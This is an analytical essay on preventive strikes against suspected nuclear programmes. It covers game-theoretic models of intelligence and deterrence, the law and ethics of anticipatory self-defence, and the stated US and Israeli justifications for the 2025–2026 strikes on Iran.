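Suppose a government strikes only when its agencies detect a programme. If they miss many programmes, the rival has good reason to build in secret, so the government can't be reassured when its agencies find nothing. If the government instead strikes regardless of what its agencies report, the rival has no reason to build and doesn't, so every strike hits a state with no programme. Neither policy makes sense for long once both sides understand it.

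Analysts can use game theory to work out what happens instead. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

### Building in secret

In the model of Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, a rival secretly decides whether to build a weapon, and the watching state then decides whether to attack. The outcome depends on four numbers:

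- d, the chance that the watching state detects a build-up
- E, the shift in the rival's favour if it completes the weapon
- c, the cost to the watching state of a preventive war
- k, the cost to the rival of building

The last three are shares of what the two states are disputing. The intelligence agencies may miss a programme but never report one that does not exist, so a positive report proves there is a programme, but there may still be one when they report finding nothing.

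If E is no more than k, the weapon isn't worth building. If E is no more than c, the watching state would not fight even over a programme it was sure of, so the rival can build in peace. The dangerous case is where E is larger than both. A rival that builds then has a chance of 1 − d of escaping notice and gaining E, so it will hold back only if

(1 − d)E ≤ k

With E at 0.5 and k at 0.05, the watching state has to detect at least 90 percent of build-ups. If it cannot, each side keeps the other guessing. The watching state always attacks after a positive report. The other two probabilities are

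chance that the rival builds = 1 / [d + (1 − d)E/c]

chance of peace after a report of nothing = k / [(1 − d)E]

The probabilities can describe how unsure each side is about what the other will do, so neither side has to choose at random.

The chance of peace is just high enough that the rival's expected gain from building in secret equals the cost. The chance of building is just high enough that, after a report of nothing, the probability that the rival has built equals c/E. This is the watching state's threshold from the previous section, for a strike that always works and carries no extra penalty for hitting an innocent state. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 40 percent.

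The rival's choices therefore move the probability to the threshold, however good or bad the intelligence is. A strike and restraint then have the same expected loss, so the government can no longer choose between them by comparing the probability with the threshold.

| Chance of detection | Rival builds | Peace after a report of nothing | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
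| 0% | 40% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 60% | 63% | 25% | 84% | 33% |
| 80% | 77% | 50% | 81% | 14% |
| 89% | 86% | 91% | 79% | 2% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

Improving detection hardly changes the risk of war until detection reaches 90 percent, when the risk drops to zero. Below that level, it mainly changes who gets attacked. Going from 60 to 80 percent cuts the chance of a mistaken war from 28 to 12 percent, but the overall chance of war falls by only three percentage points.

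Surprisingly, the rival builds more often as detection improves from zero to 89 percent. A report that nothing was found is more reassuring from a good agency than from a bad one, so the rival can build more often before such a report causes alarm. Once detection reaches 90 percent, building in secret is no longer worthwhile and the rival stops.

A government can also make building more expensive, for example by restricting exports of the equipment. Doubling k to 0.1 would reduce the detection rate needed for peace from 90 percent to 80 percent.

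The very high risk of war in the table is partly due to how the model treats bargaining. The watching state makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so in peacetime the rival gets only what it could have got by fighting. An attack therefore leaves it no worse off than peace, apart from the wasted investment. If an attack left it 0.1 worse off than peace, a detection rate of 75 percent would be enough to deter the rival. The table is useful for seeing the direction of the effects, but it is not a forecast.

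### Why more effective strikes make more mistakes

Debs and Monteiro also analyse a version that goes on indefinitely, in which a strike prevents the rival from building for a set number of periods. They prove that, where war is possible at all, lengthening this effect makes war less likely but increases the share of wars that are mistaken.

A state is willing to attack on a lower probability that a rival's programme is real if the strike would give it ten years of safety rather than two. The rival knows this and builds less often. But the watching state still attacks just as often after an ambiguous report that finds no programme, even though fewer of the states behind such reports have built anything. This is because the rate of attack depends on what the rival would gain from building, not on how well strikes work.

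Halving the cost of war in the simpler version has much the same effect. At a detection rate of 60 percent, cutting c from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 40 percent to 20. The rival then builds 38 percent of the time instead of 63, and the chance of war falls from 84 percent to 81, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 33 percent to 57. A government that buys better bombs without improving its intelligence should therefore expect to attack more often when the rival has built nothing.

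In the longer game the watching state can also offer the rival better terms for as long as it does not build. This may fail because a strike would make the concessions unnecessary for a while, which gives the watching state a reason to attack. The arrangement lasts only if the concessions needed are small enough compared with the losses from war, spread over the years of safety that war would bring. More effective strikes reduce the losses per year of safety, so they can destroy a bargain that would have lasted if strikes were weaker. Even two very patient states may be unable to sustain a peaceful bargain.

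### When the rival can open its sites

In this first model, an innocent state cannot prove its innocence. Jelnov and colleagues let it do so by opening its sites, which ends the danger of attack. In their model, intelligence can also falsely indicate a bomb as well as miss one.

The watching state cannot tell which rivals could open cheaply and which, as mentioned earlier, would sooner face an attack. In the paper's worked example, nine rivals in ten would sooner face an attack. The agencies are right 80 percent of the time, whether or not there is a bomb. Each side values the possible outcomes as follows:

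| Outcome | Rival | Watching state |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

Opening the sites lowers a rival's payoff by 0.015 if it has little to lose from opening them, and by more than 0.1 otherwise. With these values, the watching state prefers to attack if the probability of a bomb is above 53 percent.

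In a hypothetical group of 1,300 such rivals, a number chosen to give whole-number results, 130 lose little by opening their sites, so they open them and are safe. Of the 1,170 that refuse, 960 build and 210 do not.

| Rivals that refuse inspection | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, correctly reported | 768 | 768 |
| Bomb, missed | 192 | 72 |
| No bomb, wrongly reported as a bomb | 42 | 42 |
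| No bomb, correctly reported | 168 | 63 |

The last row shows that the watching state strikes 63 of the 168 rivals that the agencies have rightly cleared, or 37.5 percent. It does so because a clean report is weak reassurance about a rival that has refused inspection. Of the 360 rivals with clean reports, 192 have a bomb, which is 53 percent, exactly the threshold. If the watching state always trusted clean reports, even more rivals would build.

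The 37.5 percent figure can make the result seem more common than it is, since those 63 rivals are about 5 percent of the original 1,300. Most of the 945 attacks hit real bombs, and 11 percent are mistaken.

Two of the figures printed with the example are wrong. One is the accuracy above which the watching state stops attacking after clean reports. The paper gives 0.818, but its formula gives

(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 + 0.15) = 0.857

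The other is the highest price that a rival would pay to open its sites. The paper gives 0.333, but its formula gives

0.05 × (1 − 0.8 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.8 − 0.12 + 0.08) = 0.025

The printed 0.333 could not have been right. A rival without a bomb is only 0.05 worse off if attacked than at peace, so it would not accept a loss of 0.333 to avoid an attack. The errors do not affect the result, because the agencies' accuracy of 0.8 is below the corrected limit and the rivals that lose only 0.015 by opening would still open.

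### Poorer intelligence, more attacks

One might expect a government with poor intelligence to be more cautious. Jelnov and colleagues find the opposite. The rival knows that poor intelligence will often miss a bomb, so it is tempted to build, and the watching state, knowing this, attacks more readily. Putting other levels of accuracy into their formulas, with everything else in the example unchanged, gives these results:

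| Accuracy | Refuse inspection | Build | Attacks | Attacks on a rival with no bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 90% | 48% | 81% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 73% | 8% |
| 90% | 100% | 11% | 18% | 8% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

All the figures are percentages of all rivals. The big change comes when accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, passing the limit of 85.7 percent. Rivals then mostly stop building, and the watching state no longer attacks anyone with a clean report.

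But nearly half of the attacks that remain at 90 percent accuracy hit a rival with no bomb, compared with 11 percent at 80 percent accuracy. Bombs have become so rare that many of the alarms are false. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, the mistaken share falls as detection improves, because its intelligence agencies never raise false alarms. A government that has invested heavily in its intelligence should be cautious about acting on a single positive report, since a rival that knew about the investment had less reason to build.

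Better intelligence also makes inspections rarer. At 90 percent accuracy, even rivals that would lose little by opening their sites refuse, because they can rely on the agencies to clear them most of the time. A refusal is then no evidence that a rival has built, whereas at 80 percent accuracy a rival that refuses has an 82 percent chance of having built.

The rival also gains from better intelligence, since it faces fewer attacks. The authors point out that it might even want to leak information about itself, if leaks damaged its standing less than an inspection would. Leaking convincingly would be hard, because a rival with a bomb would want to leak the same reassuring documents.

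The finding depends on how badly the rival wants the bomb. In the example, a bomb without an attack is worth 1 to the rival, and peace without a bomb is worth 0.15. If peace without a bomb were worth 0.8 to it, and being attacked without one were worth 0.3, the watching state would never attack after a clean report, however poor its intelligence. The worst results apply to a rival that would take large risks for a bomb. A government that wrongly assumes it faces such a rival will attack too readily.

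The paper suggests that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was arguably a state with no bomb that was attacked despite a correct intelligence report. But the American agencies had reported the opposite, so Iraq is a better example of an ordinary false alarm made worse by a secretive target. The paper also argues that the United States might have attacked even if its intelligence had found no weapons, but the events of 2003 don't show whether that is true.

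### When doubt protects the rival

So far, more information has generally helped to keep the peace, but *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes conditions in which it makes peace harder to keep.

In the model, the big power has one of three kinds of leader. A dove never attacks. A hawk attacks whether or not the small power is armed. An opportunist attacks an unarmed small power but leaves an armed one alone, unless its ruler seems "crazy", which here means likely to do something like share weapons with terrorists. The small power does not know which kind of leader it faces. It can invest in weapons, though the investment may fail, and it can allow inspections, which are always accurate.

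Suppose the leader has a 40 percent chance of being a dove, 40 percent of being an opportunist and 20 percent of being a hawk. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power faces a 60 percent chance of attack and an armed one only 20 percent. The small power therefore has a strong reason to arm, and in the model it always tries to, as long as weapons are cheap enough.

If outsiders cannot see inside the small power's programme, the chance of attack is the same whether or not it has weapons. Some opportunistic leaders of the big power hold back because the small power might be armed. An unarmed state therefore gets some of the protection a weapon would give without paying for one, and may decide not to build. Ambiguity can thus reduce the spread of weapons, and it sometimes leaves every kind of big-power leader better off.

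A small power with weapons could deter an opportunist by showing them. In this equilibrium, though, it hides them because the big power would take a sudden revelation as a sign that the ruler was crazy, and might attack for that reason. A suspect that stays silent may therefore have weapons or have none.

A promise not to attack if inspectors find nothing would not solve the problem, because an opportunistic big power would break it once it knew that the small power was defenceless. Such a power can come closest to keeping a promise not to attack by leaving the sites uninspected. An inspection offer is much more useful if it comes with something that would hurt the inspecting state if it attacked later.

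A drawback of doubt is that some opportunists will attack an armed state they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. Whether the small power prefers doubt to disclosure depends on how often this happens. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not build them even with its sites open, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity, and the usual case for inspections is right.

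Baliga and Sjöström also ask what happens when the big power can speak before the small power decides whether to arm. In one possible equilibrium, some opportunists demand inspections because they want to know whether it is safe to attack. Doves and hawks both sound conciliatory, because they have already made up their minds and want the small power not to arm. The small power would therefore be wrong to take a friendly message as proof of peaceful intentions. This works only if hawks are not too common compared with doves, because otherwise the small power would arm whatever it heard.

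### Waiting until success seems near

A real programme takes years, and the watching state can reconsider each year whether to attack. Bas and Coe (2016) model this in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. In their model, unless the two states reach a deal, the watching state lets the programme run and attacks when a bomb seems imminent.

The programme has an early stage and a final stage. Each year the watching state may learn which stage the programme is in, but it often learns nothing. If it learns that the rival has reached the final stage, it attacks at once. If it learns that the rival is still in the early stage, it lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival has reached the final stage. That estimate then rises with each year in which the state learns nothing, and it may eventually attack without any new information.

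How fast the estimate rises depends on the pace of each stage. Suppose a programme in the early stage has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the final stage, and one in the final stage has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a bomb. After one silent year, the watching state should put the chance that the rival is in the final stage at 18 percent, and after four years at 52 percent. The figure approaches 100 percent if the silence continues.

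With the two rates swapped, the estimate never rises above 44 percent, however long the silence lasts. A rival that had reached the final stage would probably have finished by now, and in the model everyone would know if it had. A government that takes years of silence as a sign that the rival must be close is therefore right only if the last step is slow compared with the earlier ones.

Much of what happens next depends on chance. The rival may finish before anyone notices, or the watching state may lose patience and attack a programme still at an early stage. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival always invests if there is no deal, so a war fought too soon hits a real programme that is less advanced than feared. This mistake is usually less serious than attacking a state with no programme.

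Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence supports the model's predictions and contradicts earlier studies. Some of the cases already described also fit. American officials made their decision about attacking China in September 1964, when a test looked close, and the Soviet test of 1949 and the Indian test of 1974 were surprises of the kind the model predicts. But officials tend to put off hard decisions until they become urgent, so a late decision does not prove that they were waiting as the model describes. And the United States decided not to attack China, which shows that an imminent bomb is not enough to prompt a strike if the consequences look too severe.

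The model also implies that some measures against a programme can backfire. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the research, lists sabotage, better intelligence, missile defence and the ability to attack among these measures. A measure that discourages one state may encourage another, so a government has to consider each rival separately.

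This can happen with sabotage. In the simplest version of the model, with a single stage, the watching state attacks immediately if the rival's yearly chance of success is high enough, and otherwise tolerates the programme. Suppose the watching state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 percent chance once the rival has a bomb. War leaves each side worse off by 10 percent of the disputed value every year, and both sides count each year as worth a tenth less than the one before. The watching state then attacks if the rival's yearly chance of success is above about 22 percent.

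Sabotage that cut this chance from 30 percent to 15 would avert the war, but the rival would carry on and have an 80 percent chance of finishing within ten years. A state that expected to be left alone on those terms might start a programme it would otherwise not have risked. Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how bad the watching state thinks a war now would be compared with a nuclear-armed rival later.

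### Why the models disagree

| | What intelligence or inspectors can get wrong | What having a weapon does | What better information does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro | They miss programmes | Building one invites attack | Fewer wars, fewer of them mistaken |
| Jelnov and colleagues | They miss bombs and raise false alarms | Invites attack | Fewer attacks |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Nothing | Deters opportunists | More building, if weapons are cheap |
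| Bas and Coe | They stay silent for years | Ends the danger of attack | Depends on the rival |

The papers disagree most sharply over whether doubt makes an attack more or less likely, because they assume different things about the attacker. In Jelnov and colleagues' paper, the attacker wants to destroy a bomb and regrets hitting a state that has none, so doubt puts an innocent state in danger. Baliga and Sjöström's attacker is an opportunist who wants to attack a weak state and regrets finding it armed, so doubt protects a state without weapons.

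Which assumption is better depends partly on timing. A half-built reactor can be a good reason to attack because it cannot yet deter anyone, whereas a finished weapon that the rival can deliver is a good reason not to. Governments considering a strike usually worry about unfinished programmes, so the models in which a programme invites attack are the better guide. But Iraq's leaders in 2002 also had to think about Iran, and that relationship was closer to Baliga and Sjöström's game. Both Iran and the United States could see Iraq's refusal to open the sites, so the refusal that seemed to protect Iraq from Iran also helped to bring on the American-led invasion.

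The models leave out some important uncertainties. Each assumes that both sides know how good the intelligence is. In 2002 the American agencies did not know how weak their evidence on Iraq was, and Saddam could hardly have known more. A rival that overestimates the watching state's intelligence may be too frightened to build, while one that underestimates it may build and provoke a war that neither side expected. Jelnov and colleagues add that the attacker's intentions can be just as unclear. There is strong evidence that Saddam did not believe, even at the last moment, that the United States would invade.

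Jelnov and colleagues' model assumes that intelligence has a fixed error rate, which the rival cannot influence. In practice, rivals bury facilities, plant false documents and move equipment before a satellite passes. Analysts lean towards the worst case when war is near, so the error rate can change just when a government most needs to know it. The model also assumes that a strike always destroys the bomb, which makes attacking look better than it is.

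No government could look up its own values of E, k and r and calculate what to do. It can still ask how the suspected state would behave if it knew how well others were watching, and whether its probability estimate already allows for that. If analysts arrived at 60 percent by counting past cases, and the watching state has since become much better at detecting programmes, the true figure may be lower, because the rival has had time to notice the improvement.

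## Making the case in law and in public

A government that attacks a suspected programme normally claims a legal right to do so. Without the UN Security Council's permission, a state may use force only if it has suffered an armed attack or, on a wider reading, is about to suffer one. The threshold probability, by contrast, is based on expected losses, which can favour striking a programme that is five years from a bomb if the bomb would be terrible enough.

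### From the *Caroline* to the UN Charter

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show that its need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this test and maintained that the raid had met it.

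The UN Charter of 1945 bans the use of force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately, so attackers write letters setting out their reasons.

Lawyers disagree about how much of Webster's test survived the UN Charter. Some read Article 51 literally and say there is no right of self-defence until an attack occurs. Others say the "inherent" right it recognises must include what states could already do before 1945, so a state need not wait to be attacked. The International Court of Justice left the question open in 1986. The United States and Britain accept the wider reading, and so do many critics of the 2026 war on Iran. The *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War* (2026), which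 condemns that war, allows self-defence against "an actual or imminent armed attack".

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would deal with the threat, so a state with time for diplomacy has to try diplomacy first. Proportionality limits force to what the defence requires, which may be more force than the enemy used. A state that strikes preventively can measure its response only against its own forecast of an attack.

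More distant threats are a matter for the Security Council, which can authorise force against any threat to the peace. A state that wants to strike therefore has a lawful route, but it needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto.

### Whether "imminent" can mean the last chance

Webster's test for imminence came from a dispute over an attack on a riverboat. A state with a nuclear missile in a tunnel may give no visible warning, and once the missile is ready to launch, it may be too late to stop it. Some lawyers therefore argue that an attack is imminent when the defender is about to lose its last effective chance to prevent it, even if the attack is some way off.

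Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published an influential version of this argument in 2012, writing about attacks by terrorists and other armed groups. He listed five things to consider: how immediate the threat is, how likely an attack is, whether it would be part of a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be later chances to act with less damage.

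In April 2026 Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, cited Bethlehem in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which set out the American case for attacking Iran. Rubinstein applied a similar list to a state's nuclear weapons, asking lawyers to consider their destructive power, the danger from ballistic missiles, the state's conduct and the likelihood of later opportunities. He did not list the probability of an attack. Past conduct is some guide to that, but an enemy with a terrible record could still be very unlikely to use a bomb.

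The omission matters because running out of time to act against a programme is not evidence that an attack is coming. The same problem applied to the case for invading Iraq before it was too late.

The last chance to stop a rival getting a weapon is different from the last chance to stop it using one. Rubinstein argues that with a regime like Iran's the two are the same in practice, because a population can be defended effectively only before the regime has a weapon it can deliver. That is true if deterrence would fail, but if it would work, the defender can still protect itself after the rival is armed, and the strike is not necessary. The legal dispute over "imminent" is therefore partly a dispute about whether deterrence would work.

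### The tests in use, 1981–2003

Israel used a last-chance argument after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. It said that Iraq meant to build bombs, and that the reactor would soon be running, after which an attack could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear sites under safeguards.

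The United States voted for the resolution. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, a lawyer who has helped to draft American letters to the Council, quotes the American position that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack, and that a state's capacity to destroy another was not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By her reasoning, a similar strike might be lawful once diplomacy had failed.

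The US National Security Strategy of 2002 went much further, proposing to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This is close to the threshold calculation, in which a larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify acting. But the strategy set no minimum probability, and the uncertainty it mentions is only about when and where an attack will come, whereas in Iraq the uncertainty was about whether the weapons existed.

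Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, rejected the American doctrine in confidential advice to Tony Blair on 7 March 2003. He thought the use of force required some degree of imminence, and that international law recognised no general right to use it against future dangers. He relied instead on the Security Council, which had authorised force against Iraq in 1990. A serious breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms might revive that authority. Goldsmith thought it would be safest to get a further resolution, but that a reasonable case could be made without one. That case would need hard evidence that Iraq was not complying.

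Ten days later he told Parliament in a short written answer that the authority existed, and mentioned none of these doubts. During those ten days, his office had asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Blair's office had done so. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry later found it unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. At the time, the inspectors were reporting growing cooperation and no banned stockpiles, so it was disputed whether Iraq had committed further breaches, and the lawyer had left that question of fact to Blair, who wanted to act.

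Washington also relied on a breach of the ceasefire and, as Finucane points out, did not claim preventive self-defence. Officials had publicly argued for prevention, but their legal case was that the war enforced old resolutions. Anyone judging such a war has to consider both arguments, because evidence for one may offer little support for the other.

### The moral argument

Whether a war is legal does not determine whether it is morally right. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first when it faces a sufficient threat, meaning that the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's attack in 1967 met this test, though he doubted that Egypt had planned to start a war. He rejected wars fought only because a rival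 was growing stronger, since states grow stronger for many reasons and most do not attack.

Walzer's test depends heavily on intent, which intelligence agencies judge less reliably than capabilities. In 2002 he conceded that weapons of mass destruction might have narrowed the gap between preemption and prevention. He still opposed invading Iraq, because inspections offered another way to deal with the danger.

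David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks what would happen if every state were allowed to attack a rival over a suspected dangerous programme. A rule that permits a strike by a government confident in its own judgement also permits strikes by governments with worse judgement and worse motives. If 20 governments each act on a suspicion that has a 70 percent chance of being right, on average six of them will attack a state with no programme. The rule would also give two hostile neighbours that are both arming the right to attack each other, so each would have to fear that the other was about to strike.

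Luban allows an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. Only a state they directly threaten may act against them. He reasons that imminence matters mainly because an imminent attack is nearly certain, and that other evidence can sometimes show that an attack is nearly certain too. On this view, Israel would have a better claim to act against Iran than the United States had against Iraq. The weakness of the exception is that the threatened state decides which states count as rogues.

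In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane accept that preventive force can be justified and propose a way to discourage its abuse. A state that wanted to strike would first put its evidence to the Security Council. After the strike, an impartial commission would check whether the evidence had been right. If it had been wrong, the attacker would have to pay compensation or accept some other penalty. If it had been right, states that had opposed the strike might have to share the costs. In one version, a state blocked by the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies on the same terms.

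The commission's penalties would raise the threshold probability, as a larger loss from hitting an innocent target did in the earlier example. A state with strong evidence would lose little by agreeing to a review, so other governments could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was weak. But no such commission exists, and states have shown little interest in such reviews. After striking Al-Shifa, the United States opposed even a UN investigation.

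Defenders of preventive force can make a strong case from these materials. They can argue that the morality of a strike depends on how likely the harm is, how grave it would be and whether anything milder would prevent it, and that how soon the attack would come is only a rough guide to these. They can add that a state that builds a weapon to threaten a neighbour already wrongs that neighbour by endangering it, and that a strict rule against early action rewards the states that hide their programmes best. The facility at al-Kibar, which the CIA could not explain as anything but a reactor, fits this argument well.

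The case against is that governments know much less than that about most of their targets. The people a strike kills may be guards, technicians or passers-by who have threatened nobody, and if the intelligence is wrong, their deaths prevent no attack. The rival may also change its mind, fail to build the weapon or never use it. A strike removes these possibilities, and the attacker then can't show that the feared attack would have happened. Together these arguments support, at most, allowing a directly threatened state with no other means left to carry out a small strike on a well-understood site. They give much less support to a war against a whole country.

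### Capability and intent: Iran in June 2025

Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate on 25 March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. According to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025), she said the agencies still judged that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though open discussion of nuclear weapons had increased inside the regime. She also called Iran's stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, as Gandhi reports in *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard*.

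The IAEA was also worried about the stock. In May it reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. But Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told CNN a few days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

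When Netanyahu announced the first strikes on 13 June, he said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons, and could have one within a year or even a few months. CNN reported that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make and deliver one. President Trump said Gabbard was "wrong", according to ABC News. She then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembling one.

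These figures seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things:

| Time given | Source of the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probably under a week | Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025 | Enriching enough uranium for one device, if Iran chose to |
| Weeks to months | Gabbard, June 2025 | Producing a weapon, if Iran decided to |
| A few months to a year | Netanyahu, June 2025 | Producing a weapon, if nobody stopped Iran |
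| Up to three years | US intelligence, reported by CNN, June 2025 | Producing a weapon and delivering it to a target |

The two shortest times are measured from a decision that the American agencies did not think Iran had made. A reader can test any such claim by adding "if it decides to" and asking what evidence the speaker has of the decision. If there is none, the speaker has described only a capability and left the audience to assume the intent. The capability was still worth worrying about, because a state that can make a weapon in months leaves others little time to respond if it decides to.

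Israel did claim to have evidence of intent. Its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, told the Security Council in a letter that reliable intelligence had confirmed a significant acceleration of Iran's secret weapons work. He also referred to a "critical development" that he did not describe. His ambassador forwarded the letter in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Israel may have known things that the American agencies did not, and a government has good reasons to protect its sources.

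But the United States did not repeat Israel's claim when it explained its own strikes in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). It mentioned a "potential nuclear device" and Iran's refusal to limit enrichment, and did not call the threat imminent. As an ally that had joined the attack, the United States had good reason to use the strongest evidence available, so the omission is weak evidence against Israel's claim.

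### Changing aims in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump gave "a host of objectives", in the words of Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*. Officials then gave several accounts of why the war was necessary:

| Date | Who | Stated reason or aim |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Trump | Destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy; ensure it never has nuclear weapons |
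| 2 March | White House, to Congress | Protect US forces, the homeland, allies and shipping |
| 2 March | Israel's UN ambassador | Remove an immediate threat; end the nuclear programme; destroy missiles; break Iran's network of armed groups |
| 4 March | Trump | Iran was within two weeks of a nuclear weapon |
| 21 April | Rubinstein | Continue a conflict that had never ended |

The White House (2026) listed missile sites, mine-laying equipment, air defences and command posts among the first targets. In a letter, Iran's Mission to the UN (2026) reported strikes on the Natanz nuclear site on 1 and 21 March. The United Nations (2026) included the Israeli ambassador's list of aims in its live coverage.

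A government can honestly have several aims in a war, but each needs its own evidence. If it adds aims as the war goes on, it can always point to one that still justifies the fighting. An imminent nuclear weapon might justify bombing a nuclear site, but it would not by itself justify sinking a navy. Some politicians also hoped the war would bring down Iran's rulers. Newsmax, citing the Washington Post, reports that the National Intelligence Council had judged before the war that even a large assault was unlikely to do that. A government can guard against shifting aims by writing down its aim on the first day, along with what would show that it had achieved the aim or no longer needed to.

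Trump's two-week claim is the easiest to check. According to Time (2026), he told congressional leaders, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon." The day before, Grossi had said the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. Shortly before the war, Trump's Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had said that Iran was "not enriching right now".

Gabbard testified again on 18 March 2026. Her office's written statement said that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the American strikes of June 2025, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. She left that passage out when she spoke, and told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and "maintained intention" to rebuild its enrichment programme. The agencies had seen a large capability in 2025 but no decision to build a bomb. In 2026 they saw an intention to restore that capability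 and little sign that Iran had begun. They did not publicly report a bomb under construction in either year.

Asked whether the nuclear threat had been imminent, Gabbard said only the president could decide that, according to The Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard declines to say whether there was an 'imminent nuclear threat'*. The president decides whether a threat is serious enough to act on, but intelligence agencies should estimate how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. If only the president can judge whether a threat is imminent, nobody can use an intelligence report to dispute his judgment.

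### The letters and the replies

The United States and Israel both wrote to the Security Council on 10 March 2026. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026), the United States described the war as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". It argued that any judgement of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Israel argued that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have been beyond the reach of any effective defence (Meletis, *The attack on Iran at the UN*, 2026). Nine months earlier, Sa'ar had told the Council that Israel was using the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran getting nuclear weapons. The first attack may have created another opportunity, but that would mean Sa'ar was wrong to call the earlier one the last.

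In April Rubinstein dropped the claim that had been most prominent in public. He wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence at all. The State Department put his memorandum on its website but did not send it to the media, ThePrint reports. His argument runs as follows:

1. Iran and the groups it supports attacked American forces more than 100 times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024.
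2. These attacks created an armed conflict, which Israel and the United States joined in self-defence.
3. A conflict ends only when the fighting stops with some stability and permanence.
4. The ceasefire of June 2025 was a pause for talks, which failed, while all sides planned for more fighting.
5. The attack of February 2026 therefore continued an existing conflict, and the United States did not have to show again that force was necessary or proportionate.

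Finucane answers most of these steps in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). Trump announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025. Iran's barrages of 2024 followed Israeli attacks, including one on an Iranian government building in Damascus. Arming a militia does not make a state responsible for everything the militia does. Rubinstein took his test for when a conflict ends from the rules on how armies must behave in war, which apply as soon as a single soldier is captured, but a different body of law governs when a state may start using force. Finucane notes that Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine in 2022, and that nobody thinks this made the invasion lawful.

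Rubinstein's facts about 2024 are stronger than this reply suggests, since firing hundreds of missiles at a country is an armed attack on almost any definition. The last step of his argument is weaker. He cites an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, who said only that a state need not reassess imminence before each action against an armed group it is already lawfully fighting. Rubinstein extends this to fighting between states, and to necessity and proportionality. If he were right, any two enemies that had exchanged fire and never made peace could attack each other whenever they liked, so Iran could have used the same argument to justify a surprise attack on Israel.

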